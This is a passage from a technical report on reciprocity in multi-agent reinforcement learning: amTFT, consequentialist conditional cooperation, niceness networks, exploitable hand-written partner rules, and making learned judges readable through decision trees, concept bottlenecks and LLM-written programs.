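Two stubborn agents do badly, however, and Stastny and colleagues show why. Suppose each option is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing only its own policy, and player 1 insists on the first option while player 2 insists on the second. Player 1 gets 2 in player 2's preferred outcome, so it can earn at most 2 against player 2's policy. Likewise, player 2 can earn at most 1 against player 1's policy. Each player would get that much by giving in to the other, but when both insist, both get 0. Changing the threshold or punishment length cannot remove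 this trade-off, because an agent that gives in rewards its partner for holding out.

### When punishment fails to hurt

Punishment by the selfish policy, D₁, deters a partner only if it lowers the partner's reward, as it clearly does in Coins. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest that the equivalent in business might be to stop trading with the partner. This would hurt the partner only if it was profiting from the trade.

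Cleanup shows how this can go wrong. When Wei and colleagues trained players selfishly, they again got one cleaner and one eater in all ten runs. Their average totals and equality scores allow a rough estimate of what each player earned in a game of 1,000 steps:

| | Trained on the group's reward | Trained selfishly |
|---|---|---|
| Both players together | 180 | 120 |
| The player who cleans | about 5 | about 20 |
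| The player who eats | about 175 | about 100 |

If an amTFT agent used these policies with a partner whose cooperative role is to eat, punishment would cut the partner's reward from about 175 to 100 or less. If the partner's role were to clean, punishment would raise its reward from about 5 to at least 20, and no value of k would satisfy the written condition. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that mutual selfishness lowers the partner's reward enough, so a designer has to test that assumption for both sides of the game.

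Training the second policy to hurt the partner, as Stastny and colleagues and Morri and colleagues did, makes the punishment less likely to be harmless. It can also hurt the punisher more. In CleanUp-Lite, a zapped player can't clean the river, so the punisher gets fewer apples too. Morri and colleagues' switching agent hit its partner with only about 12,000 of its 60,000 zaps.

A punishment that normally hurts the partner may still be too weak if the partner has a better reply than its selfish policy, D₂. The dominance assumption rules out a better reply, but D₂ learned to play against an opponent that stays selfish forever. A partner that expects cooperation to resume in ten turns may do better by preparing for it, for instance by cleaning the river so that apples are ready.

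In the earlier worked example, 41 turns of punishment at 0.1 points each were meant to outweigh a gain of 2 points. If the partner found a better reply to the punishment and lost only 0.04 points per turn, it would lose 1.64 points in total and still profit from cheating. The multiplier α provides some margin for this. With α = 2, cheating remains unprofitable as long as the real loss per turn is at least half the estimate.

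Lerer and Peysakhovich expect D₂ to be close enough in practice, but suggest a repair. The designer trains a new policy in games where the opponent plays D₁ for k turns and then cooperates, and lets the learner see k. The agent then uses the value of this learned reply, instead of the value of D₂, to work out how long to punish. This should make punishments longer where D₂ was a poor reply. The repair requires another training run, which may also fail to find the best reply, and the designer has to repeat it whenever D₁ or the cooperative policy changes.

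Deterrence also depends on how the partner learns, because punishment that leaves a learner with no reward gives it little to learn from. When Lerer and Peysakhovich trained new learners in Coins, the one that faced a pure defector instead of amTFT learned very slowly, because a fully trained defector takes coins so quickly that a beginner hardly ever reaches one.

Lerer and Peysakhovich could not get the same experiment to work in Pong. A learner will stop cheating only if it gives enough weight to the points it will lose much later, during the punishment. They report that this required a low discount rate, and that A3C, their training algorithm for Pong, was unstable at such rates. Their usual setting for Pong made each step count 99 per cent as much as the one before, so a point lost 300 steps later would count for only 5 per cent of its value, compared with 74 per cent if the setting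 were 99.9 per cent.

The failure leaves no evidence that a learning partner would respond to amTFT's rule in Pong, though it doesn't show that the rule is wrong for that game.

### Partners unlike those in training

Self-play trains each of amTFT's policies with only one kind of partner, but in use both policies face unfamiliar partners. Switching between the policies can also create unfamiliar situations. In Cleanup, a long punishment could leave the river dirtier than two trained cooperators would let it get, so the cooperative policy would have to resume in a state it has rarely seen since early training. Tests in Coins would not reveal this problem, because its board is small and any two players soon explore it.

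Researchers test for unfamiliar partners by cross-play, which pairs agents that trained separately. In games where the players share a goal, recent results are fairly reassuring:

- *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that five separately trained driving agents did about as well with one another as with copies of themselves.
- In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), game-playing programs written by different AI models remained compatible, though some pairs did worse than a program paired with itself. The best results came from pairing GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1.
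- *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough* (2026) compared agents from different implementations of one training method in the cooperative game Yokai. They worked together about as well as agents from separate runs of a single implementation.

*Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) reports a less favourable result, that agents from two training methods depended on the procedure that had produced their practice partners. However, all of these players wanted the same outcome, so an unfamiliar move was at worst a mistake. In a social dilemma, such a move may be an attempt to cheat, and a reciprocating agent may respond by punishing.

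Agents that do well with copies of themselves can do badly with others when interests conflict. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) held tournaments between several kinds of learning agent. The table shows their results in a version of Coins, on scales where 1 is the best score among the five entrants and 0 the worst.

| | Playing other methods | Playing a copy |
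|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| M-FOS | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| DUOS | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary learner | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Reciprocator | 0.00 | 0.95 |

SHAPER and M-FOS learn to influence how an opponent learns, and Reciprocator gives itself extra reward based on how it affects the opponent's returns. The agent that scored highest against other methods scored lowest when paired with a copy of itself. Reciprocator scored near the top with a copy of itself but came last against other methods. Its ranking is weaker evidence, because it did not pass Lee and colleagues' check against its published results in this game. The rankings also changed from game to game. M-FOS came first in the Stag Hunt and last in Chicken, where both players get nothing if neither swerves.

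DUOS, Lee and colleagues' method, uses a learned procedure to update its policy after each match. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies of DUOS ended up cooperating in 99.8 per cent of rounds. Against a simpler learner, DUOS cooperated in only 16.4 per cent of the final rounds, while the learner did so in 92.9 per cent. A developer who tested DUOS only against copies of itself would have seen almost perfect cooperation and no sign that it exploits weaker partners.

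Similar shifts occur between language models. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), models with at least 32 billion parameters cooperated fully with one another in the Prisoner's Dilemma. When any of them played a model with 8 billion parameters, which tended to defect, both came to defect. Step-by-step reasoning weakened both patterns. The larger models' response was reasonable, since tit-for-tat also defects against a defector, but tests among the larger models alone would not have shown it.

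Knowing a partner's identity can reduce cooperation. In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) trained 32 agents that chose partners for the Prisoner's Dilemma. When the agents could see each partner's identity but only its last move, mutual cooperation fell below 30 per cent of interactions, because defectors had learned to pick out the unconditional cooperators and avoid the agents that retaliated. When the agents could see a partner's last five or ten moves, mutual cooperation rose above 50 per cent.

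Training with more varied partners seems to help agents learn to cooperate. The agents in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) learned to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma when they trained with a mixture of other learners and simple fixed strategies, but ended in mutual defection when they trained only with one other learner. Piche and colleagues used a training method called Advantage Alignment to produce language models that reciprocate and resist exploitation even by agents trained for it. The agents in both studies learned to reciprocate, whereas amTFT's reciprocity comes from its written rule. Training with more varied partners could still prepare amTFT's two policies for a wider range of situations.

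## Written measures in place of learned ones

amTFT judges its partner's moves against those of a trained policy, so training errors affect its judgement even when it uses rollouts. A designer can avoid this by writing the measure by hand. The agent could track its own score, for example, or count the coins its partner steals. It would still need trained policies for cooperating and punishing, but a person with a record of the game could work out when punishment should start.

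### Judging by the agent's own score

In *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information*, Peysakhovich and Lerer, who also built amTFT, describe an agent that doesn't use its partner's moves at all. A consequentialist conditional cooperation (CCC) agent cooperates while its own average reward per turn is above a threshold, and otherwise plays its selfish policy:

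threshold = (1 − α)R + αS

R is the agent's long-run average reward when both players cooperate, and S is its average when it cooperates with a partner that always cheats. The designer sets α between 0 and 1, and a higher value makes the agent more lenient.

With Axelrod's payoffs, R is 3 and S is 0, so α = 0.1 gives a threshold of 2.7. Suppose the agent has averaged 2.5 over 100 rounds. It is 20 points short, so it starts to defect. If the partner cooperates, the agent gets 5 points a round, and its average passes 2.7 after nine rounds. If the partner defects too, the agent gets 1 point a round and never cooperates again. amTFT fixes the length of a punishment when it begins, but a CCC agent's partner can end the punishment sooner by making up the loss. Peysakhovich and Lerer call this "giving flowers to apologize".

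A weakness of this average is that it responds slowly to defection after a long run of cooperation. After 1,000 rounds of mutual cooperation, the agent has 3,000 points and needs only 2,700 to meet the threshold, so its partner could defect more than 100 times in a row before the average fell below it.

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove two guarantees about the long run:

- If the partner always follows the cooperative policy, both players' average rewards approach those of mutual cooperation.
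- If the partner's behaviour keeps the agent's long-run average below the threshold, the partner's own average is no higher than under mutual defection.

The proof of the first guarantee assumes that the agent averages at least R against a cooperator, even if it sometimes plays selfishly. Its total therefore rises further above the threshold over time, until bad luck can no longer bring it back below. For the second guarantee, an agent whose average stays below the threshold eventually plays selfishly on every turn. The proof assumes that the two selfish policies form an equilibrium, so the partner can then do no better than mutual defection.

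Neither guarantee covers a partner that keeps the agent's average just above the threshold. In the Prisoner's Dilemma example, such a partner could defect in almost a tenth of the rounds and average nearly 3.2 points instead of 3.

Both guarantees also require the game to be ergodic, which here means that the players' long-run average rewards depend only on their policies, not on luck, how the game started or what happened early on. This can fail in Harvest, a game in which players pick apples. An apple patch never regrows once the players have stripped it, so the agent's average reward could stay low however well its partner behaved afterwards, and the agent would keep punishing.

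### The learned parts of the threshold

In a short game, bad luck can give the agent a low score even with a cooperative partner. The working version of CCC therefore recalculates the threshold on every turn from two batches of simulated games. In one batch both players cooperate, and in the other the agent cooperates and its partner defects. The agent replaces R with the score that a small fraction q of the cooperative games fall below, such as a tenth, and S with the average score from the other batch. The designer chooses both q and α.

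This takes much less computation than amTFT's rollouts. With 32 games in each batch, the agent simulates 64 turns for each real one, compared with 10,000 in the earlier example of rollouts. The designer can also calculate the thresholds once, before the agent plays.

Anyone can read q and α in the rule, but the threshold depends on the trained policies. If the cooperative policy earns little for the agent, the threshold is low and the agent tolerates more defection. For example, in Wei and colleagues' lopsided Cleanup pairs, the player who cleaned earned only about 5 points out of 180. A CCC agent trained for that role would keep cooperating with a partner that took nearly all the apples.

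An advantage of CCC is that the agent doesn't have to observe its partner. Peysakhovich and Lerer tested this in Fishery, where two players catch fish on opposite sides of a lake and cannot see across it. Fish start young on one side and mature as they swim to the other. A young fish is worth 1 point and a mature one 3, so the players score the most in total if each leaves the young fish alone. CCC agents kept cooperating with cooperators and soon stopped cheats from fully exploiting them.

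A learned measure might have worked poorly in Fishery, where Peysakhovich and Lerer could not train cooperative policies with methods that rely on a value function. They suspect this was because their networks had no memory and a player sees much the same thing after eating a fish as after letting it swim across.

### When losses are rare and large

Peysakhovich and Lerer also compared CCC with amTFT in the Pong Player's Dilemma, using the same trained policies for both. They then made the game riskier. When the other player scores, a player loses 20 points with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, instead of always losing 2 points, so the average loss is the same. Each risky game lasted 1,000 steps.

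| | Self-match | Safety | Incentive to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCC, ordinary Pong | 0 | −4.6 | +3.3 |
| amTFT, ordinary Pong | −1.6 | −5.2 | +2.6 |
| CCC, risky Pong | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| amTFT, risky Pong | −3.6 | −3.1 | +2.5 |

CCC and amTFT did about equally well in the ordinary game and in Coins. In Pong, amTFT's incentive of 2.6 supports the 2.5 in the original paper's text over the 0 implied by its appendix, although the games here had fixed lengths.

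In the risky game, CCC was no longer safe, and a partner did better by cheating it than by cooperating. This happened because most goals in that game don't change the agent's score. Against a cheat, a pure cooperator concedes about 12 goals in an ordinary game. In the risky version, there is a 28 per cent chance that none of 12 goals lowers the agent's score, and without a loss the agent has no evidence against its partner. The first loss then takes away 20 points at once, nearly as much as a pure cooperator loses in a whole ordinary game. By then, the partner has earned a point for every goal.

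amTFT avoids this delay because it estimates what a shot is likely to earn the partner, and a goal still earns the partner 1 point whether or not the agent loses 20. But amTFT needs more simulated games to average out the rare losses, and two amTFT agents did worse together in the risky game than in the ordinary one. Two CCC agents still cooperated almost perfectly.

A longer game would give CCC more time to detect the cheating, but CCC would still treat bad luck as evidence against the partner. Peysakhovich and Lerer conclude that a good agent needs evidence about intentions as well as outcomes.

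### Niceness, counted or learned

CCC measures what happens to the agent, whatever the cause. A designer can instead write a measure of what the partner does. In 2019, Eccles and colleagues wrote such a measure and also trained a network to do the same job, so the written and learned measures can be compared directly.

In each of their games, one player is an ordinary selfish learner. The others, called imitators, receive their own rewards minus a penalty proportional to

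(imitator's niceness − selfish learner's niceness)²

An imitator therefore loses reward for being either nicer or less nice than the selfish learner. This reciprocity rule is written by hand, but it is part of the training reward. The trained agent has no switch between a cooperative and a punishing policy, so someone who reads the rule can tell what training encouraged but not when the agent will retaliate.

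A player's niceness is the sum of the scores for its past actions, with recent actions counting more. In Coins and Cleanup, an action loses 5 per cent of its weight with each step, so it counts about half as much after 14 steps. In Harvest, the weights fall with each apple eaten instead. For the written version, Eccles and colleagues chose a score for each game:

| Game | Written score |
|---|---|
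| Coins | −1 for taking a coin of the other player's colour |
| Cleanup | +1 for removing waste from the river |
| Harvest | the number of other apples close to the one eaten, up to 3 |

The learned version uses a "niceness network", which needs no such definition. It scores the selfish learner's action a in state s as

niceness = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V and Q both estimate the imitator's future reward, V before the selfish learner's action is known and Q afterwards. An action is nice if it leaves the imitator better off than expected.

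The expected outcome depends on how the selfish learner usually behaves. Suppose the imitator loses 2 points per theft and the selfish learner steals half the time in a certain position. V is then −1, so a theft scores −1 and leaving the coin scores +1. If the selfish learner steals 90 per cent of the time, V is −1.8, and a theft scores only −0.2. If it always steals, a theft scores 0. amTFT would record the same debit for all these thefts, because it compares them with a cooperative policy.

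An agent that punished negative niceness would therefore overlook a completely predictable thief. Imitators are partly protected from this problem because they compare two scores from the same network. If a theft by the selfish learner scores −0.2, a similar theft by the imitator does too, so the imitator can still match the selfish learner's behaviour.

The Reciprocator, a later agent described in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024), had this problem of shifting expectations. This agent, which came last against other methods in Lee and colleagues' version of Coins, keeps a balance of how much its partner has helped or harmed it, minus how much it has helped or harmed the partner. It gets extra reward for helping the partner when the balance is positive and for harming the partner when the balance is negative.

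In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a simple learner began to cooperate with the Reciprocator. Once this cooperation became predictable, it no longer counted as help, and the Reciprocator went back to exploiting the learner. The learner then defected more, which made the Reciprocator cooperate again, and the cycle repeated. Zhou and colleagues train the baseline on many past games, which slows a partner's ability to shift it but does not prevent the shift.

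### Actions the niceness network has rarely seen

The niceness network learns only from the selfish learner's actions but also has to score the imitator's, which it does as if the imitator were in the selfish learner's place. This requires both players to have the same actions, observations and payoffs, so the method does not suit asymmetric games. Even in Coins, Eccles and colleagues had to swap the colours in one player's observations.

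If the imitator does something that the selfish learner rarely does, the network has little basis for a score. Lerer and Peysakhovich dealt with a similar problem by adding more varied games to the training data. Eccles and colleagues instead discouraged the imitator from taking such actions. The network estimates how likely the selfish learner is to take each action, and training penalises the imitator for

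the sum over actions of p × log(p / p′)

where p is the imitator's probability of taking the action and p′ is the estimate for the selfish learner. Suppose the imitator takes an action 20 per cent of the time. If the selfish learner takes it 10 per cent of the time, the action adds about 0.14 to the sum. If the selfish learner takes it 0.1 per cent of the time, it adds about 1.06.

This penalty makes the imitator copy the selfish learner's way of playing as well as its niceness. Eccles and colleagues separated the two effects in Cleanup by removing the copying penalty and the niceness reward in turn. Agents with only the copying penalty did no better than selfish learners, so copying could not explain the cooperation. Agents with only the niceness reward sometimes cooperated, but less consistently across training runs.

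### Results in Coins, Cleanup and Harvest

Both kinds of imitator did better than groups of selfish learners in all three games. Coins had one imitator, and the other two games had four.

In Coins, players with either measure earned more together and took fewer of each other's coins, but did not reach amTFT's near-perfect cooperation. Because Eccles and colleagues had rebuilt the game, they do not compare their results numerically with amTFT's.

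In Cleanup, both versions did far better than selfish learners, and the niceness network came close to the written measure. In a typical game, the selfish learner cleaned the river from time to time and several imitators joined in. Its cleaning depended on the imitators. When Eccles and colleagues put copies of the trained selfish learner together and let them keep learning, the copies soon cleaned less and earned less.

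The written measure had a clearer advantage in Harvest. At one stage of training, all the groups became better at picking apples and stripped the patches too early. Groups with the niceness network later learned to pick more sustainably, but those with the written measure recovered sooner, earned more and left the apples in better condition. Their training task was easier because they did not have to learn which actions were harmful.

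To measure reciprocity itself, Eccles and colleagues trained another network to predict the players' actions in Cleanup. They measured one player's influence on another by the strength of the network's internal connection from the first to the second.

| | Selfish learner's influence on imitators | Imitators' influence on selfish learner | Imitators' influence on one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written measure | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
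| Niceness network | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

Among selfish learners alone, the figure was 0.27. Agents using the written measure therefore responded strongly to the selfish learner, while those using the niceness network responded only slightly above this baseline. The gap is large, though the exact ratio means little because the figures come from separate prediction networks. The results also show that groups can earn similar rewards even when one kind of agent reciprocates much less clearly.

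Eccles and colleagues checked the niceness network's outputs in 100 games of Coins. The average score was −0.35 when the selfish learner took the imitator's coin, −0.004 when it took its own coin and 0.007 when it took none. The network had therefore learned to distinguish theft from harmless play without being given a definition of it.

Its scores are harder to interpret as amounts of harm, because they differ from the 2 points a victim loses in a theft. Part of this difference is expected. In an example from one game, the network gave lower scores to moves towards the imitator's coin, so some of the blame for a theft is assigned to the approach. The averages don't show how much of the remaining difference is error. They also come from a single training run in the simplest of the three games, where the right answer is easy to state.

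### Clear responses and complex games

Eccles and colleagues think amTFT did better in Coins because it switches between two very different policies, so a partner that is still learning can more easily connect its cheating with the punishment. An imitator adjusts its behaviour gradually, which makes the connection harder to learn.

They argue that their own method scales better to complex games. It does not need a simulator or a single agreed cooperative policy, and it can respond to partial cooperation. They suggest combining a learned measure of niceness with a switch between separate policies.

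The switching agent that Morri and colleagues built later is close to this combination. The switch brought no clear benefit in CleanUp-Lite, and they point out that this game has no single defecting strategy, since a player can either zap its partner or neglect the river. A clear switch is of limited use if the designer can't say what the punishing policy should do.

### What a written measure can miss

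A written measure requires someone to know in advance what counts as harm. This is easy in Coins, where a player does harm by taking a coin of the other player's colour. In Cleanup, the written measure is the amount of waste removed, which leaves out other ways to help or hurt. For example, players can fine one another, but a fine does not affect the written score. A niceness network could in principle learn to count fines, because a fine lowers the imitator's reward.

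The designer can check whether a measure tracks the players' interests. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) classifies people playing Cleanup as cooperators if they contributed more than a certain amount. Players averaged 372 points when everyone in the group cooperated and 110 when nobody did. The amount contributed was therefore a useful guide to what benefited the group, though not every act of cleaning was necessarily useful.

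Learning the standard from the group is no safer. Tang and colleagues trained two agents in Coins with a method called CNM, which gave them extra reward for punishing in line with the group's consensus. The agents ended up punishing every action and never learned to collect coins.

A measure that is easy to read may also be easy to exploit. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a large set of test games with ready-made partners. Some of these partners use short, hand-written Python rules to switch between simple behaviours that networks were trained to carry out. One partner in Coins cooperates until the other player takes three of its coins within 150 steps, then takes coins of any colour for the next 150 steps.

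Agapiou and colleagues say that the other player does best by taking only its own coins. But under the rule as stated, a player could steal two coins in every 150 steps and never face punishment.

The paper describes another loophole in Clean Up, its version of Cleanup. Some partners clean only when at least three others are cleaning. In a group with five such partners, the newcomers need to help only at the start. They can then stop, because the partners' own cleaning is enough to keep one another going. The rule depends on the number of cleaners, not on whether a particular player is doing its share.

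Harvest is the hardest case for a written measure, because taking an apple is harmful only if it damages the future supply. Eccles and colleagues acknowledge that this game has no clear measure of cooperation and that their count of nearby apples is an approximation. In the version of Harvest that Agapiou and colleagues describe, an eaten apple has a 2.5 per cent chance of regrowing on each step if at least three apples are nearby, 0.5 per cent with two and 0.1 per cent with one. The written score falls less steeply, from 3 to 2 to 1.

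A larger problem is that each apple eaten adds a score of zero or more to a player's niceness, never a negative one. Suppose early in a game one player has eaten ten apples with one neighbour each, and another has eaten two apples with three neighbours each. With the weights that Eccles and colleagues used, the first player's niceness is about 8.0 and the second's is 5.85, so the greedier player gets the higher score. A player that has eaten nothing scores 0. The effect fades after many apples because older scores lose weight, but the early apples matter in a game where patches can disappear for good. Even so, imitators with this measure did better in Harvest than those with the niceness network.

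## Inspecting the learned parts or turning them into readable code

A designer who can't write a good measure of harm, as in Harvest, can train a network and then try to make it readable. One way is to copy the network into a decision tree, and another is to make it work through quantities that people have named. A designer can also skip the network and have a language model write the strategy as a program. Programs of this kind have learned to reciprocate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the studies of trees and named quantities described here used agents that were not designed to reciprocate.

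### Copying a policy into a tree

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a coin is within two squares, in which each path ends in an action. A tree of depth 6 uses at most six questions per decision and has at most 64 endings.

The obvious way to copy a network is to record its games and fit a tree to its choices. But the tree will make some mistakes, which lead to positions that the network never reached, and the recordings don't show what to do there. A method called VIPER therefore lets the tree play, looks up what the network would have done in each position the tree reached, adds these answers to the data and fits a new tree. It repeats this several times, giving more weight to positions where a bad move is costly:

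weight = V(s) − the lowest Q(s, a) of any action a

The weights come from the original agent's value functions. If these are inaccurate for moves that a trained policy never makes, as amTFT's can be for thefts, the tree may get too little training on the positions that matter most.

*MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended VIPER to teams by growing the agents' decision trees together, so that each tree allows for what the other agents will probably do. The three test tasks were short simulations in which agents covered landmarks, chased prey or guarded a target. When one agent used a tree of depth 6 and the rest kept their networks, its team retained more than 75 per cent of its original performance in every task.

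Growing the trees together helped when teammates had to divide the work. Two defenders with trees of depth 4 succeeded in about 77 per cent of games against a range of opponents, compared with 33 per cent when each tree was trained separately. A designer who copied amTFT's two cooperative policies into trees separately might likewise get trees that no longer coordinate. Chen, Milani and colleagues later matched the performance of such methods with much less running time in *Making Teams and Influencing Agents* (2025).

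These results measure how well the trees perform, not their fidelity, which is the share of positions in which the copy chooses the same action as the original. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a tree earned 23.3 per cent more reward on average than the network it was copied from. The higher reward benefits anyone who uses the tree, but it also means the tree can't be an exact description of the network.

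### What 98 per cent fidelity means

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, directly measured how closely decision trees matched the networks they were distilled from. The networks controlled five simulated drones that exchanged messages while looking for three targets on a 20-by-20 grid. The trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9 per cent of 20,000 positions that were not used to fit the trees.

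Each tree needed about 1,800 questions to do this, as well as inputs that Farooq and Iqbal had designed by hand, such as the distance to the nearest target. With only the drones' raw observations, fidelity was 78.2 per cent. A person can follow any single decision, which takes at most 15 questions, but can hardly keep the whole tree in mind. Farooq and Iqbal suggest that auditors look at small parts of it, such as the 8 to 15 questions that lead to possible collisions.

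A disagreement rate of 2.1 per cent adds up to about four different actions per drone in a game of 200 steps. Farooq and Iqbal prove a limit on how much this can matter:

chance of a bad event with the network ≤ chance with the tree + H × ε

Here H is the number of steps and ε is the disagreement rate. With H = 200 and ε = 0.021, the last term is 4.2. A probability can never exceed 1, so the limit adds no information.

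They therefore ran the original networks in 10,000 games and compared the results with their calculations from the trees. The chance of a collision was 0.2 per cent for the networks and 0.3 per cent for the trees. The chance of finding all three targets differed more, at 48.2 per cent for the networks and 43.8 per cent for the trees. This is because about 68 per cent of the disagreements occurred where a drone had at least three others within communication range, and only 7 per cent where it was close to a collision.

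The drones started in random positions, and Farooq and Iqbal warn that their results don't cover unusual starts, such as all the drones beginning in a cluster. A high fidelity score is evidence only about positions like those in the test, and a partner looking for a way to cheat may seek out other positions.

A tree that matches a network on recorded positions may stop matching it once the tree is in control. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a tree's actions closely tracked those of a network that balanced a pole. When the tree did the balancing itself, it switched rapidly between pushing one way and the other, whereas the network had pushed smoothly.

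### A two-branch judge for Coins

An invented example shows how a faithful copy can still ruin a reciprocity rule. Suppose a network judges whether the partner is trying to steal the agent's coin, and a designer replaces it with this tree:

- If the partner is next to the agent's coin, record a defection.
- Otherwise, record nothing.

The designer compares the two judges on 1,000 positions from games with both thieves and cooperators.

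| | Positions | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner is not next to the coin | 900 | no defection | no defection |
| Thief is about to take the coin | 80 | defection | defection |
| Cooperator is passing the coin on the way to its own | 20 | no defection | defection |

The tree agrees with the network in 98 per cent of positions. But when the partner is a cooperator, every defection the tree records is a false alarm. If each false alarm adds 1 to the running total and the threshold is 1.5, the agent will punish an innocent partner the second time that partner walks past a coin.

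The advantage of the tree is that a reader can find this fault without playing a game, by seeing that the question ignores where the partner is going. The designer could ask instead whether the partner took the coin. The tree would then stop blaming a partner who is only passing by, but it would miss failed thefts, which the network would have caught. If the test games never had two of the agent's coins on the board at once, the score of 98 per cent would not measure how either tree compares with the network in that case.

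Learned parts can be turned into readable formulas as well as trees. *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026) describes a simulated grazing agent whose network could be replaced by a one-line formula. The agent moves towards the most grass if the amount exceeds a number based on its age. The formula gave the wrong action in only 3 of 512 cases. According to the paper, even a tree with five questions takes more work to understand than the formula, because a reader has to trace each path.

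Another option is to train a decision tree from the start, as in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024). The tree is then the agent itself, so it doesn't have to match another model. It is still unclear whether a tree small enough to read could judge defection well in a game like Harvest.

### Decisions that pass through named concepts

A concept bottleneck policy has two parts. The first turns the agent's observations into a list of named quantities, such as "partner is near my coin", and the second chooses an action from that list alone. Training minimises

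loss from the usual reward training + λ × error in the named quantities

where λ sets how much the accuracy of the list counts. The correct values come from the game software during training.

A reader can inspect the list during play, or overwrite an entry and see how the agent responds. In Coins, for example, one could change "coins my partner stole recently" from 0 to 3 and check whether the agent starts to punish.

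Grupen, Omidshafiei and colleagues developed this approach for groups of agents in *Concept-based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), a thesis with a chapter on the same work, applies it to Clean Up. This is the closest test to this report's subject because Clean Up is a social dilemma, but the agents were ordinary learners with a small extra reward for cleaning.

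By overwriting entries in the agents' lists and analysing the effects, the researchers found that one agent was free riding on another, which was not apparent from the rewards alone. The fourth agent regularly left the orchard to clean the river, and the first moved in to eat the apples that grew where the fourth had been. The first agent's behaviour depended on two entries, the nearest pollution and the direction the fourth agent was facing. When either entry was wrong, the first agent lost its way and collided with the second, so their rewards rose and fell together, which at first looked like coordination.

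Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much the choice of concepts matters. Two defenders had to stop two attackers from reaching a goal, and either side could remove an opponent by tagging it. The full list of concepts covered the attackers' strategy, which attacker to pursue, whether it was within range, and the attackers' positions and orientations.

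| Defenders' network | Win rate in simulation |
|---|---|
| No named concepts | 0.19 |
| All five concepts | 0.83 |
| Without position and orientation | 0.23 |
| Without position and orientation, but with an unnamed channel | 0.51 |

The unnamed channel let 23 more numbers pass from the first part of the network to the second. It more than doubled the average win rate, although results varied widely between training runs. Someone reading only the three remaining concepts would therefore have missed much of what the defenders were using.

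The unnamed channel also made mistakes harder to correct. When Zabounidis and colleagues moved the defenders from simulation to real robots, the network with all five concepts won only 25 per cent of its games, because it often misjudged the concepts. Supplying the correct values raised this to 95 per cent. With the unnamed channel, the same kind of correction did not help, and the win rate fell from 10 per cent to zero. Each test had only 20 games, but the contrast is large.

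### Leakage

A model can use unnamed information even without a separate channel for it. In an example from *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), an image classifier's concept "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, because the name helps the classifier identify men. This is called leakage, and it is hard to notice because it doesn't make the classifier less accurate.

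A judge in Coins could do the same. Suppose that when the partner is near, the entry for "partner is near my coin" is 0.90 if the partner has never stolen and 0.94 if it has. A reader would take both as "yes", but the second part of the network could use the difference to decide whether to punish. The reader would then infer from the list that the agent was punishing its partner for where it stood, when the real reason was the partner's record of stealing. Overwriting the entry with 1 would not be a fair test either, because it would erase the hidden signal. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that leakage makes concepts harder to interpret and less useful to change.

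Rounding every entry to 0 or 1 would remove the difference between 0.90 and 0.94, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) reports that some leakage remains after rounding. For instance, a network could give a wrong answer for an unimportant concept in certain positions and use the error as a signal.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests image classifiers for leakage by giving each image another image's concept labels and retraining the model. The shuffled labels contain no information about the right answer, so a model that still classifies images well must be getting that information some other way. One type of model leaked strongly in the tests, while the new type the paper proposes showed no sign of leakage. A designer could run the same test on a judge of defection, using recorded games instead of images.

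Researchers can also look for concepts in networks that nobody trained to use them. The 2023 thesis describes earlier work in which simple linear formulas could predict strategic concepts from activity inside the policy network of AlphaZero, a program that plays board games. This shows that the network contains the information, but not that it uses that information to choose moves. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* used a related technique to study language models during training on Diplomacy, a game of negotiation and betrayal. It found patterns such as role-playing and switching between languages, which are very different from a judgement that a partner has cheated.

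### Strategies written as programs

In an open-source game, each player submits a program that can read the other player's code before choosing its moves. Researchers studied these games in theory for years, but programs were poor at analysing each other's code. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), this analysis was so unreliable in a 2013 tournament that the top finishers ignored their opponents' programs.

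Language models have made it more practical to write strategies as readable code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had the model Kimi K2 write Python programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and Coins. After each ten-round match, the model could read its opponent's last program and rewrite its own.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time and settled on variants of tit-for-tat, but in Coins they became more complicated. One Coins program tried each of its possible moves, simulated a greedy opponent's reply and chose the move with the best resulting score. A patient reader can follow every step, but the program is much harder to summarise than tit-for-tat.

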